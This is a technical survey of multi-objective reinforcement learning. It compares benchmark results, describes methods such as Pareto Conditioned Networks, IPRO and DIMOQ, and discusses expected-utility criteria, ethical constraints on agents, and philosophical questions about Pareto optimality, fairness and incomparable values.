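Hu and Luo tested PA2D-MORL on seven simulated robot tasks, most of which trade forward speed against energy use. Over six runs, it had the highest average hypervolume on all seven. Liu and colleagues tested PSL-MORL on five of these tasks with six seeds, and it had the best average rank among eight methods. Neither paper tested the other's method, but both tested PGMORL, so their results can be roughly compared.

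| Robot | PGMORL, in Hu and Luo | PA2D-MORL | PGMORL, in Liu and colleagues | PSL-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (millions) | 4.85 | 5.74 | 4.82 | 5.36 |
| HalfCheetah (millions) | 5.78 | 5.79 | 5.77 | 5.92 |
| Ant (millions) | 6.28 | 6.81 | 6.35 | 8.63 |
| Swimmer (ten thousands) | 2.57 | 3.19 | 2.57 | 3.22 |
| Hopper (tens of millions) | 1.91 | 2.21 | 2.02 | 1.95 |

PGMORL's scores are similar in both papers, so the papers probably use the same scales. PA2D-MORL scores higher on Walker and Hopper, and PSL-MORL scores higher on the other three environments, although the Swimmer results are almost equal. Some of the improvements within each paper are also very small. On HalfCheetah, PA2D-MORL beat PGMORL by about 0.1%, much less than the variation between runs.

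The hypervolumes also partly reflect a survival bonus rather than good trade-offs. In Hu and Luo's tasks, the rewards for speed and energy both include the same bonus for staying "alive", so a robot gains on both objectives merely by staying upright.

A score doesn't show how much training a method needed. According to Shu and colleagues, the standard settings for PGMORL use 30 million environment steps on Walker and 120 million on a humanoid robot. PD-MORL, which uses a single weight-conditioned network, needs 10 million on each but takes more computing time.

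The results for Fruit Tree Navigation are harder to believe. In this task, an agent walks down a branching tree to collect fruit, and each of the fruit's six nutrients is an objective. On the smallest tree, Liu and colleagues report the same hypervolume, 6,920.58, for PSL-MORL, PD-MORL and Envelope Q-learning. They also say that PD-MORL and Envelope Q-learning found only one policy there. If PSL-MORL had found that policy and others not dominated by it, its hypervolume should have been higher. Either the figures or the description is probably wrong.

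### A desired return as an input

In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022), the user specifies a desired return instead of weights for the objectives. The network takes the state, the desired return and the desired number of remaining steps, and gives each action a confidence score for reaching that return in that many steps.

The training is supervised, so the network learns from examples with known answers. The agent creates these from its own episodes, and even poor episodes are usable because each one shows how to get the return it earned. Suppose the agent waits in the afternoon, which earns (0, 1), and then follows C in the evening, for a total of (4, 2). This episode provides two examples. In the afternoon, with two steps left and a desired return of (4, 2), the right answer is to wait. In the evening, with one step left and a desired return of (4, 1),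 the right answer is to follow C.

The agent starts with random episodes and gradually asks for more:

1. It picks a non-dominated return from its stored episodes at random.
2. It raises the target on one objective by a random amount, up to the standard deviation of the non-dominated returns on that objective.
3. It runs an episode with this target, and after each step it subtracts the reward from the desired return and one from the steps remaining.
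4. It stores the episode and periodically retrains the network.

Storage is limited, so the agent discards episodes whose returns are far from the best found so far, with an extra penalty for those in crowded parts of the space. This keeps examples of many trade-offs, including ones like B.

The method can reach B because the user can ask for (2, 2) directly, without a weighted sum. In Deep Sea Treasure, the method found all ten treasures. The radial algorithm, which trains a separate policy for each set of weights on the gradients, found only the two extremes.

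Yet the radial algorithm's average hypervolume was 22,437, about 98% of the 22,845 that Pareto Conditioned Networks achieved. In Van Moffaert and Nowé's version of the game, the same two treasures cover only 66% of the hypervolume of the full front. The reference point probably explains the difference. If its time value is −200 instead of −25, the ten treasures have a hypervolume of 22,855, close to the result for Pareto Conditioned Networks. The missing treasures show up much more clearly in a measure of the worst shortfall from the front, where lower is better. Reymond and colleagues report 0.039 for Pareto Conditioned Networks and 0.667 for the radial algorithm.

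They also tested it on traffic lights controlled from images, and on a grid world with up to nine objectives. An evolutionary method matched or beat theirs on the worst shortfall with up to four objectives, but did significantly worse with more.

The main weakness of Pareto Conditioned Networks is that lucky episodes can mislead training. Suppose an action gives (4, 4) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise. After a lucky episode, the network learns to choose this action to get (4, 4), although the action's expected return is only (2, 2). Röpke and colleagues therefore describe Pareto Conditioned Networks as a method for environments without random transitions.

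### Ruling out one region at a time

Röpke and colleagues' own method, called Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation or IPRO, can handle random transitions and still reach B. It begins by finding the best policy for each objective. For the home-energy agent, these are A and C, so any other Pareto-optimal policy must lie in the square between (1, 1) and (4, 4). IPRO then sends a series of queries to a single-objective solver, which has to find a Pareto-optimal policy that beats a given vector on every objective:

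1. The first query is (1, 1), and the solver returns B, worth (2, 2). IPRO can now ignore everything that B dominates and everything better than B on both objectives, since a policy there would have dominated B.
2. Two rectangles remain. IPRO queries (1, 2), the lower corner of one of them. No policy beats it on both objectives, so IPRO closes that rectangle.
3. It queries (2, 1), finds nothing and closes the other. The front is complete.

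At each stage, the unexplored corners limit how much better an undiscovered policy could be than the nearest known one on any objective. This limit is 3 units before the first query and 1 unit once IPRO has found B. A user can stop the search when the limit is small enough.

IPRO gives priority to queries at the corners where a new policy could add the most hypervolume, which with two objectives means starting with the largest rectangle. This order affects how quickly the method makes progress but not which policies it can eventually find.

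The number of queries still grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each objective's range contains $N$ steps of the permitted error, $m$ objectives require at most

$$N^m - (N-1)^m$$

queries. For an error of 5% of the range, that is 39 queries with two objectives, 1,141 with three and 29,679 with four. Each query is a reinforcement learning problem in its own right.

The guarantee also assumes that the solver always returns a correct answer. For deterministic policies with memory, each query is NP-hard, so Röpke and colleagues use neural networks as approximate solvers. The networks take the queried vector as an input, so IPRO can reuse them across queries, and they are trained to maximise a version of the Chebyshev rule measured from that vector. If training fails to find a policy that exists, IPRO wrongly closes a region. It corrects this error if it later finds a policy in that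 region, but otherwise the error remains.

Röpke and colleagues tested three versions of IPRO, each with a different learning algorithm (PPO, A2C or DQN), on Deep Sea Treasure, Minecart and Reacher over five seeds. Deep Sea Treasure has a concave front. In Minecart, the agent uses a cart to collect two ores and tries to save fuel. Its transitions are random and its front is convex. Reacher is a robot arm with four targets and a mostly convex front. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best known front, so lower is better. The columns use different scales.

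| Method | Deep Sea Treasure, 2 objectives | Minecart, 3 objectives | Reacher, 4 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS (weighted sums) | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

As expected, the weighted-sum methods did badly on the concave front and best on Minecart. By hypervolume, IPRO was only comparable to the other methods on Minecart and Reacher, even though the shortfalls on Reacher ranged from 2.84 to 18.95. The true fronts of these two tasks are unknown, so Röpke and colleagues estimated them by pooling the policies from all the methods, which means that a trade-off every method missed would not count against any of them.

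IPRO generally needed more experience than its competitors, because it learns one policy per query while they learn many at once. The results also depended heavily on the solver. DQN did much worse than the other two solvers on Minecart and Reacher, perhaps because it chooses actions by applying the Chebyshev rule to the rewards the agent has collected in the current run, whereas IPRO's queries concern the average return over many runs.

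## Good on average, or acceptable in every case

A policy's value vector is an average over many episodes, so it can describe an outcome that never happens. For example, a daily coin toss between policies A and C averages (2.5, 2.5) but never produces that result on any single day. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the household judges the average or each day separately.

### Two ways to apply a utility function

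Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of discounted returns from a single episode and $u$ the user's utility function. There are two ways to score a policy $\pi$:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

The expression on the left is the utility of the average return, which researchers call the scalarised expected returns criterion. The one on the right is the average of the returns' utilities, or expected scalarised returns. They are equal if the utility function is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can differ.

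Suppose the household's utility is the worse of its two values, and that A, B and C each give the same return every day.

| Policy | Daily return | Average return | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between A and C | (1, 4) or (4, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 1 |

The coin toss is the best option by the utility of the average, but B is best by average utility, and the coin toss is then no better than A or C. The coin toss's average of (2.5, 2.5) dominates B's (2, 2), so a Pareto front that allows randomised policies leaves out B, the only option here that never gives a value below 2.

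The choice of criterion depends on whether a good day can make up for a bad one. The coin toss is a good policy if the household cares only about its total comfort over the winter, but not if a frail resident could fall ill on any cold day.

The designer also has to decide how long an episode is. If a hundred-day winter counts as one episode, with a new toss each day and no discounting, the worse of the two totals averages about 238, compared with 200 for B. Average utility then favours the coin toss too, although each day is the same as before.

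### Patients, clients and lotteries

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend average utility for choosing a medical treatment, because each patient cares about their own result, not the average over all patients. They recommend the utility of the average for a logistics company that balances delivery time against fuel, because the company makes many deliveries and cares about overall performance.

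Röpke, Hayes and colleagues give a numerical version of the medical case in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), with each treatment scored on effectiveness and comfort. One treatment is equally likely to be fully effective but very uncomfortable, scoring (1, 0), or comfortable but useless, scoring (0, 1). Another always scores (0.45, 0.45). The patient wants a balance, so the utility function multiplies the two scores. The risky treatment's average score is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the steady treatment's score and has a utility of 0.25, compared with 0.2025. But the risky treatment's average utility is zero, because every patient scores zero on one objective.

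Deschamps and colleagues describe the same problem for a delivery company that wants to make as many deliveries as possible without neglecting either of its two large clients. One algorithm picks a policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If one policy serves only the first client and the other serves only the second, the deliveries are even on average, but in every episode one client gets nothing and might cancel its contract. A policy that keeps track of past deliveries can serve both clients within the same episode.

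One reply is that a lottery can be fair when a good is indivisible. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to a single dose of a drug, and half a dose would help neither. If one of them gets the dose, the outcome is (1, 0) or (0, 1), with one number for each patient. Tossing a coin gives both an equal chance, which seems fairer than always choosing the same patient. If utility is the lower of the two numbers, average utility doesn't reflect this difference, because it is zero for the coin toss, for always choosing the same patient and even for throwing the dose away. The utility of the average outcome is 0.5 for the coin toss and zero for the other two.

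This is a good argument for some lotteries, but it doesn't justify tossing a coin between A and C, because the household can choose B instead. The delivery company can also take turns. In the treatment example, effectiveness and comfort are objectives for the same patient, so there are no rival claimants who each deserve an equal chance.

### Why stored averages mislead an agent

Many multi-objective versions of Q-learning store an average return vector for each action and apply the utility function to it. This gives the utility of the average return, even when the user wants the highest average utility. Vamplew and colleagues call the resulting errors value function interference.

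They demonstrate it with a single choice between two actions and three objectives. The utility is twice the first value minus the product of the other two. The risky action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 14 − 5 = 9. The safe action always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 16 − 9 = 7. The risky action is therefore better every time. But its average outcome is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so an agent that has learned the averages correctly will choose the safe action.

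Vamplew and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on this problem with many combinations of learning rate and exploration, running 100 trials of 500 episodes for each. With learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Only very high learning rates worked, probably because they keep the estimate close to the latest outcome instead of the average. Such high rates are unlikely to work in more complex random environments.

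Pareto Q-learning would still make this error. The safe action's vector dominates the risky action's average vector, so the algorithm would discard the risky action before the user saw it.

Interference can also occur in an environment without randomness. In another test, the agent first chooses between two routes. One leads to a choice between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), and the other leads to (8, −3, −3) if the agent then acts well. The first route is better, but the agent rates the two actions at its end equally. If it breaks the tie at random, it learns the average of the two returns and may reject the route. Always breaking ties in favour of the lower-numbered action reduced the number of wrong final policies by 1,493, almost 30% of all trials. Vamplew and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to changes during learning in which action the agent rates best.

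Utility functions with a threshold are also sensitive to overestimated returns, which Q-learning often produces. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the policies in the same order, but a function with a threshold may not. In a simulated choice among ten submarine policies, Vamplew and colleagues set a threshold of −13 for time. Adding 2.5 to every estimate made a policy with a true time value of −14 appear to meet the threshold and moved it from eighth place to first. An agent with a minimum standard for safety could similarly choose a policy that falls just short of it.

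### Comparing whole distributions of returns

If only the average utility matters, an algorithm should compare the probabilities of different returns before discarding a policy. For a policy with random return $\mathbf{G}$, let

$$F(\mathbf{v}) = P(G_i \le v_i \text{ for every objective } i)$$

be the probability that an episode does no better than $\mathbf{v}$ on any objective. Röpke and colleagues say that one policy distributionally dominates another if two conditions hold:

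- Its $F(\mathbf{v})$ is never higher than the other policy's, for any $\mathbf{v}$.
- On at least one objective considered alone, its probability of scoring no more than a given amount is never higher and is sometimes lower.

For example, a treatment that gives (0.85, 0.45) or (0.45, 0.85) with equal probability dominates one that gives (0.80, 0.40) or (0.40, 0.80). But the coin toss between A and C does not dominate B, because it has a probability of 1/2 of doing no better than (1, 4) on either objective, and B has no chance of doing that badly. B doesn't dominate the coin toss either, because B never does better than (2, 2) on either objective and the coin toss always does better on one. Both stay in the distributional undominated set, which contains the whole Pareto front and often many other policies.

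Röpke and colleagues extended Pareto Q-learning into an algorithm called DIMOQ, which learns this set. DIMOQ records how often each reward occurred instead of averaging the rewards, and it stores sets of return distributions instead of sets of value vectors. It first estimates the transition probabilities from random exploration and then keeps them fixed, because every small change to them would create new distributions. It combines and prunes its sets as Pareto Q-learning does, except that it uses the new dominance test.

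The sets grow quickly, so DIMOQ rounds the distributions to three decimals and limits the size of each set by grouping similar distributions. Röpke and colleagues tested it on random problems with two objectives, using five seeds for each size:

| States, actions and time steps | Average undominated set | Share on the Pareto front | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2 and 3 | 13 policies | 39.9% | 1 minute 21 seconds |
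| 10, 3 and 5 | 372 policies | 6.3% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 15, 4 and 7 | 639 policies | 3.4% | 17 hours 1 minute |

Seventeen hours is a long time for a problem with 15 states, and few users could compare 639 policies. A second pruning step removes policies dominated by a random mixture of others, but it left 53% of the set in the largest problems.

The extra policies can be worth having. In a case study, Röpke considers a user whose utility is the worse of the two values. The best policy on the Pareto front had an average utility of 5.37, while a Pareto-dominated policy in the larger set had 6.49. For a user who multiplies the values, the same dominated policy scored 49.59, compared with 34.87 on the Pareto front.

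However, the proof that the set contains a best policy covers neither of these users. It applies to two objectives and assumes that an improvement on one never becomes more valuable as the other rises. But users who want balance often value extra comfort more when sustainability is already high.

The algorithm can therefore discard the policy such a user would want. Suppose one policy gives (1, 1) or (4, 4) with equal probability, and another gives (1.5, 4) or (4, 1) with equal probability. The worse of the two values averages 2.5 under the first policy and 1.25 under the second, but the second distributionally dominates the first. Röpke acknowledges that this test is weaker than the standard definition of dominance for random vectors, which is harder to check. The standard test would keep both policies because it also compares the chance of doing well on both objectives at once, and only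 the first policy can reach (4, 4).

### Training agents to stay within a limit in every episode

When the designer already knows the utility function, the agent doesn't need a set of policies. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents to maximise average utility in Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources and fight creatures. They defined three moral rules that lower the agent's score when it follows them. No Killing forbids killing harmless animals, Sustainability forbids harvesting more than eight units of wood, and Proportional Force forbids killing hostile creatures more than five tiles away.

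The agent's two objectives were its game score and a penalty for each violation. Singh and colleagues compared four methods over 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three seeds for every setting:

- Fixed penalties subtract 10 points for each violation, and some versions also end the episode after one or several violations.
- Weighted sums vary the weight on the penalty.
- A Lagrangian constraint adjusts the price of a violation during training to keep the average number of violations below a limit.
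- A per-episode utility function gives almost full credit for the game score if the episode stays within a budget of violations, and almost none otherwise.

With a budget of one violation, the utility function also subtracts 1 for each violation. A game score of 34 is therefore worth about 33 with one violation and about −2 with two. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, so the rewards add up to the episode's utility. The agent also observes its running totals, so that its actions can depend on whether it has already used its budget. The rewards add up exactly to the utility only without discounting, and Singh and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in the main experiment.

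The methods were almost indistinguishable in average score and average violations. Adding the per-episode agents to the others increased the hypervolume on No Killing by only about 6%, from 0.0249 to 0.0264. Hypervolume uses each policy's average, so it cannot show whether violations are spread evenly across episodes or concentrated in a few.

The differences appeared in the distribution of violations. Singh and colleagues matched agents with similar scores on No Killing and evaluated each type over about 2,400 episodes:

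| Method | Average game score | Episodes with any killing | Episodes with more than one | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of one | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent kept to its budget most reliably, but its advantage was small. It went over budget in roughly 10 episodes, compared with 31 for the Lagrangian agent. It also killed something in more episodes, since its utility function penalized the first killing only lightly. The weighted-sum agent did much worse, partly because it committed more violations overall in exchange for a higher score. A larger budget didn't help the per-episode agent. With four permitted killings, its score fell slightly to 33.2, and its worst tenth of episodes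 averaged 2.1 killings.

To check whether the running totals alone explained the result, Singh and colleagues gave them to a weighted-sum agent. Its worst tenth averaged 1.12 killings, close to the 1.18 for an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar score. This suggests the objective made the difference, but the comparison is not exact because both agents scored about 1.5 points less than the per-episode agent.

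If the designer wants no violations, simpler methods do nearly as well. Agents with fixed penalties and no early termination scored 31.8 and killed in about 1% of episodes, while the strictest per-episode agents scored 30.9 and almost never killed. Without any moral penalty, agents scored 37.1 and killed in 95% of episodes.

The other two rules provide weaker evidence. On Sustainability, the per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. But its reported average for the worst tenth of episodes is 1.14 violations. If all the episodes were pooled, that average would be at least 2, because a tenth of them had two or more violations. The figure may be an average over seeds that behaved very differently, and one seed did collapse. Proportional Force was hardly a test, since even unconstrained agents rarely broke the rule.

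The Proportional Force results show a risk of learning a utility function from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a network to imitate their moral rule by comparing pairs of past episodes. Under Proportional Force, none of those episodes had more than one violation. At a game score of 40, the network rated three violations (−21.9) higher than one (−26.2).

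## What Pareto optimality decides in a moral conflict, and what it leaves open

A designer who wants an agent to respect several moral values can combine them into one reward or score each value separately. Separate scores let people see when the values conflict. It is less clear how much a Pareto set helps them resolve the conflict.

### What a single score hides

Any rule for combining scores gives the same result to some very different actions. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* calls these cases collisions. Averaging gives 0.5 both to an action that scores (0.5, 0.5) on two moral values and to one that scores (1, 0). Taking the minimum gives 0.2 to both (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).

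The average gives (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) the same score. Neither dominates the other, so the equal scores hide a choice between serving both values moderately and serving one fully. The minimum gives (0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2) the same score, so an agent that uses it can't distinguish them, even though (0.2, 0.8) dominates because it is better on the second value and no worse on the first.

If an agent has learned a combined score of 0.5 for each of three actions, it may as well choose among them at random. But suppose the actions' scores on the two separate objectives are (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The random choice then settles a moral question without anyone knowing there was one.

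Someone who has thought about (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) may consider them equally good, and their tied averages then represent that view correctly. But the person has to see both vectors to form that view, and an agent that stores only the average cannot show them. This is a good reason to keep the scores separate, though it does not favour any particular way of choosing between the vectors.

### The dispute over scalar reward

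In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their reward is a single number, which they said could represent weighted combinations of objectives. They regarded multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one component. They repeat the points about policies like B and changing preferences, and also argue that no single number can represent a strict order of priority among objectives. But they accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation.

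They also doubt, on biological grounds, that one signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This argument is weaker because, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains, a fixed function can turn several drives into one number, and if their importance varies with the circumstances, the state can include the circumstances. According to the paper, goals with limits, such as gathering food while keeping risk below a threshold, pose a more serious difficulty for a single signal.

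Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is preferred or they are equally good.
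- Transitivity: if the first option is at least as good as the second, and the second as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: a preference between two options stays the same if each is mixed with a third option in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if one option is between two others in the ranking, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor, which may depend on the step.

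A limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose an agent must keep its average safety score at zero or above and otherwise earn as much as it can. Its options, written as (earnings, safety), are a cautious one at (1, 0), a risky one at (3, −1) and an idle one at (0, 1). The agent prefers the cautious option to the risky one because the risky one breaks the limit. But if the cautious and risky options each have a half chance of being replaced by the idle one, their averages become (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0). Both are now within the limit, so the agent prefers the risky option.

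These results partly support both sides. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof by Miura that reward vectors can express more than single rewards, but *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that Miura also found tasks that no reward vector can express. If someone has already chosen a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a single reward is enough to teach it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this by giving the agent +1 whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. A household that had chosen a policy like B could train an ordinary agent with this reward, but the reward would not have helped the household discover B or compare it with A and C.

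Vamplew and colleagues' safety argument does not depend on whether a single reward could produce intelligence. Like Hayes and colleagues, they do not want engineers to settle trade-offs that other people should decide. They add that an agent with separate objectives could notice an unfamiliar trade-off and ask for help. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory, where the agent has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety and production. The agent has this advantage only if the designer has included animal safety among its objectives.

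### Omitted and sacrificed values

Pareto dominance can produce some agreement even in a moral conflict. People who disagree about how much comfort and sustainability matter can all discard the policy worth (2, 1), because B dominates it.

But this agreement depends on which values the designer has listed. Suppose B relies on cameras in every room and scores 0 on privacy, while the discarded policy uses no cameras and scores 3. With privacy included, the vectors are (2, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 3), and neither dominates, so the household has discarded a policy it might have preferred.

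Omitting an objective can also make a bad policy look undominated, but only if another policy equals it on all the included objectives and beats it on the omitted one. For example, two versions of C might both be worth (4, 1), but one sells data about the residents' movements. The version that doesn't sell data dominates the other only once the designer adds privacy as an objective.

A designer who notices a missing value in time can add it as an objective, but each addition makes it rarer for one policy to dominate another. An added objective can also keep a bad policy in the Pareto set. If a manufacturer listed time spent using its app as an objective, a policy could stay in the set by doing well on that alone. Values also change after training, and Deschamps and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has formulated a reward vector whose length can vary. An agent trained on an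 old list of values may therefore have already discarded the policy that people now want.

A different objection is that a policy can sacrifice one value completely and still be Pareto optimal. If a policy is the only one to achieve the highest score on some objective, no other policy can dominate it, however badly it does on the others. For example, a policy worth (5, 0) would join A, B and C in the Pareto set.

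The Pareto set lists the options but doesn't determine which one to choose. Its extreme policies show how much of the other values must be given up to maximize one. Sometimes an extreme is right, as when a household with a newborn baby puts warmth first during a blizzard. A designer who wants to rule out extremes can set minimum standards, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) suggests setting one for each virtue. Choosing these standards is a moral judgement, much like choosing a reference point for hypervolume, and Pareto dominance doesn't determine where to set them.

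### Rights and duties

Suppose one objective is the number of people the agent injures, counted negatively. One policy deliberately injures one person today, which prevents the agent from accidentally injuring two people tomorrow. The other injures nobody today but accidentally injures two people tomorrow. If the policies score equally on every other objective, the first dominates because it scores −1 instead of −2. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be deliberately injured could still reject it. The dominance result depends on treating that right as a quantity of harm to minimise.

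Rewards can depend on acts as well as consequences. For example, a designer can penalize lying even when the lie does no harm. But the agent still adds up the penalties, so one lie is acceptable if it avoids two.

The best reply is for the designer to remove every policy that violates a right and compare only the rest by dominance. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a "deontic guard" that blocks forbidden actions before any other part of the agent chooses. Deschamps and colleagues cite a similar argument by Ugo Pagallo, that coordinating AI agents takes rules as well as values.

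The filter should not be a limit on averages, because good behaviour in some cases could then offset violations in others, as the idle option offset the risky one. If every available action violates somebody's rights, the filter removes them all, and the agent still needs a way to rank the violations, which is the original conflict.

### Objectives that stand for people

When each objective is one person's welfare, choosing between policies raises questions of fair distribution. Pareto dominance cannot rank (5, 0) against (3, 3), even though the second gives both people a reasonable amount and has a higher total.

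*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) uses a stricter test. It sorts the numbers in each vector from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)} \le v_{(2)} \le \dots \le v_{(m)}$, and replaces them with running totals:

$$L(\mathbf{v}) = \big(v_{(1)},\ v_{(1)}+v_{(2)},\ \dots,\ v_{(1)}+\dots+v_{(m)}\big)$$

One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals Pareto-dominate the other's. Suppose the two numbers for each home-energy policy now describe the comfort of two residents, and there is a fourth policy worth (3, 2):

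| Policy | Comfort of the two residents | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | (1, 5) |
| B | (2, 2) | (2, 4) |
| C | (4, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Fourth policy | (3, 2) | (2, 5) |

The fourth policy Lorenz-dominates the other three, although it Pareto-dominates only B. The Lorenz test is impartial between the residents, so A and C are equally good. It also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it does not reverse their positions. For example, (2, 3) is better than (1, 4).

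Without the fourth policy, this test leaves A and B unranked, because B gives more to the worse-off resident and A has the higher total. Impartiality can also be inappropriate, since A and C are equally good by this test even if one resident is ill and needs the warmth more, unless the designer adjusts the scores for need. The test also requires comparable units, so it is better suited to weighing two people's comfort than to weighing comfort against sustainability.

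### Values without an agreed scale

Ghasemi and Crowley note that moral objectives usually have no common numerical scale, so a ranking based on a combined reward depends on the units used. Pareto dominance never compares units of different values, so it might seem to avoid this problem.

Pareto optimality avoids comparisons between values, but in reinforcement learning each value still needs its own scale. A value vector contains averages, and an average depends on the distances between outcomes as well as their order. Suppose one policy always scores 2 on fairness, another scores 0 or 5 with equal probability, and the two are equal on every other objective. The second averages 2.5, so it dominates. If the designer takes the square root of each fairness score before averaging, the first policy scores 1.41 and the second about 1.12, so the first dominates. Both scales put the outcomes in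 the same order, and there may be no fact about fairness that makes one of them correct.

The designer can instead compare the probabilities of reaching each level of fairness, as the distributional methods in the previous section do. The risky policy has a higher chance of scoring 5 and also a higher chance of scoring 0, so neither policy is better at every level and both remain in the set. For this comparison, the designer only has to rank the outcomes on each value, but it usually leaves many more policies to choose from. If fairness scores accumulate over several steps, the designer still has to decide how to add them.

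### Incomparable values and unknown preferences

A Pareto set does not show why nobody has chosen from it. The household may have a definite preference between A and C that it hasn't told the agent. Alternatively, comfort and sustainability may be incomparable in this case, so that neither policy is better and the two are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang discusses this possibility for virtues such as justice and mercy. Bowling and colleagues, citing her, distinguish incomparability from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana has compared them and would be equally satisfied with either.

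A small improvement to C can show whether the household is indifferent between A and C. If it is, the household should prefer a slightly better version of C, worth (4.1, 1), to A. If the household still cannot choose, it was not indifferent. Joseph Raz used this pattern as a mark of incomparable values. The pattern does not prove incomparability, because someone unsure about the right trade-off might react the same way.

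The distinction matters when an agent asks people what they want. If the household is unsure, experience or further questions can help it discover a preference. If the values are incomparable, there is no preference to discover, so the household's answer is a decision, and a different answer next month would not mean that either answer was mistaken. Software that fits weights to the household's answers can produce equally precise weights in both cases.

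Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single reward rules out incomparability because of the completeness condition. They quote Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length. Some options may therefore seem incomparable only because the question about them is incomplete. For example, "Which plan suits this family this winter?" has an answer even if "Is comfort better than sustainability?" does not.

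A person may overlook a moral conflict because they lack a fact. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin, 2023) describes someone about to start a washing machine without knowing that the power grid is under strain and may need a coal plant. An adviser linked to the grid could reveal the conflict between convenience and ecology. The paper contrasts this with a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting and must decide whether to stop, a conflict between values.

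Their third example is *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner must choose which of her two children will be killed, and both will die if she refuses. Love for her children is the value on both sides, so the conflict does not arise from two values lacking a common measure. If each option is scored by a vector with one number for each child, refusing to choose is dominated because both children die, and the other two options are undominated. This is correct, but a better scale or more information would not remove the wrong in either choice.

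### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining the preferences of several people. It also applies to moral values if each objective takes the place of a person. It makes three assumptions:

- On each objective, a gamble is worth its expected score.
- The overall ranking of gambles satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, so it follows the expected value of some overall utility.
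- The overall ranking respects the Pareto condition. Two gambles with equal expected scores on every objective are equally good, and a gamble that does better on one objective and no worse on the others is better.

The overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the objectives, with positive weights, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking.

The home-energy policies show why. Let $f$ be the overall utility of a value vector. A coin toss between A and C has expected scores of (2.5, 2.5). By the Pareto condition, it is exactly as good as a policy that delivers (2.5, 2.5) every time. By the second assumption, it is also worth the average of A and C. Therefore

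$$f(2.5,\ 2.5) = \tfrac{1}{2}f(1,\ 4) + \tfrac{1}{2}f(4,\ 1)$$

The same reasoning works for any two vectors and any probabilities, so $f$ must be linear. This makes it a weighted sum, and no weighted sum selects B.

Anyone who prefers B to both A and C has to reject one of the assumptions, and which one depends on which of the previous section's two criteria they use. Suppose again that the household's utility is the worse of its two values. If the household maximises average utility, it rejects the Pareto condition for gambles, because it prefers B to the coin toss even though the toss has higher expected scores on both objectives. If it maximises the utility of the average, it keeps the Pareto condition but rejects independence, because it gives A and C a utility of 1 each but the toss between them 2.5.

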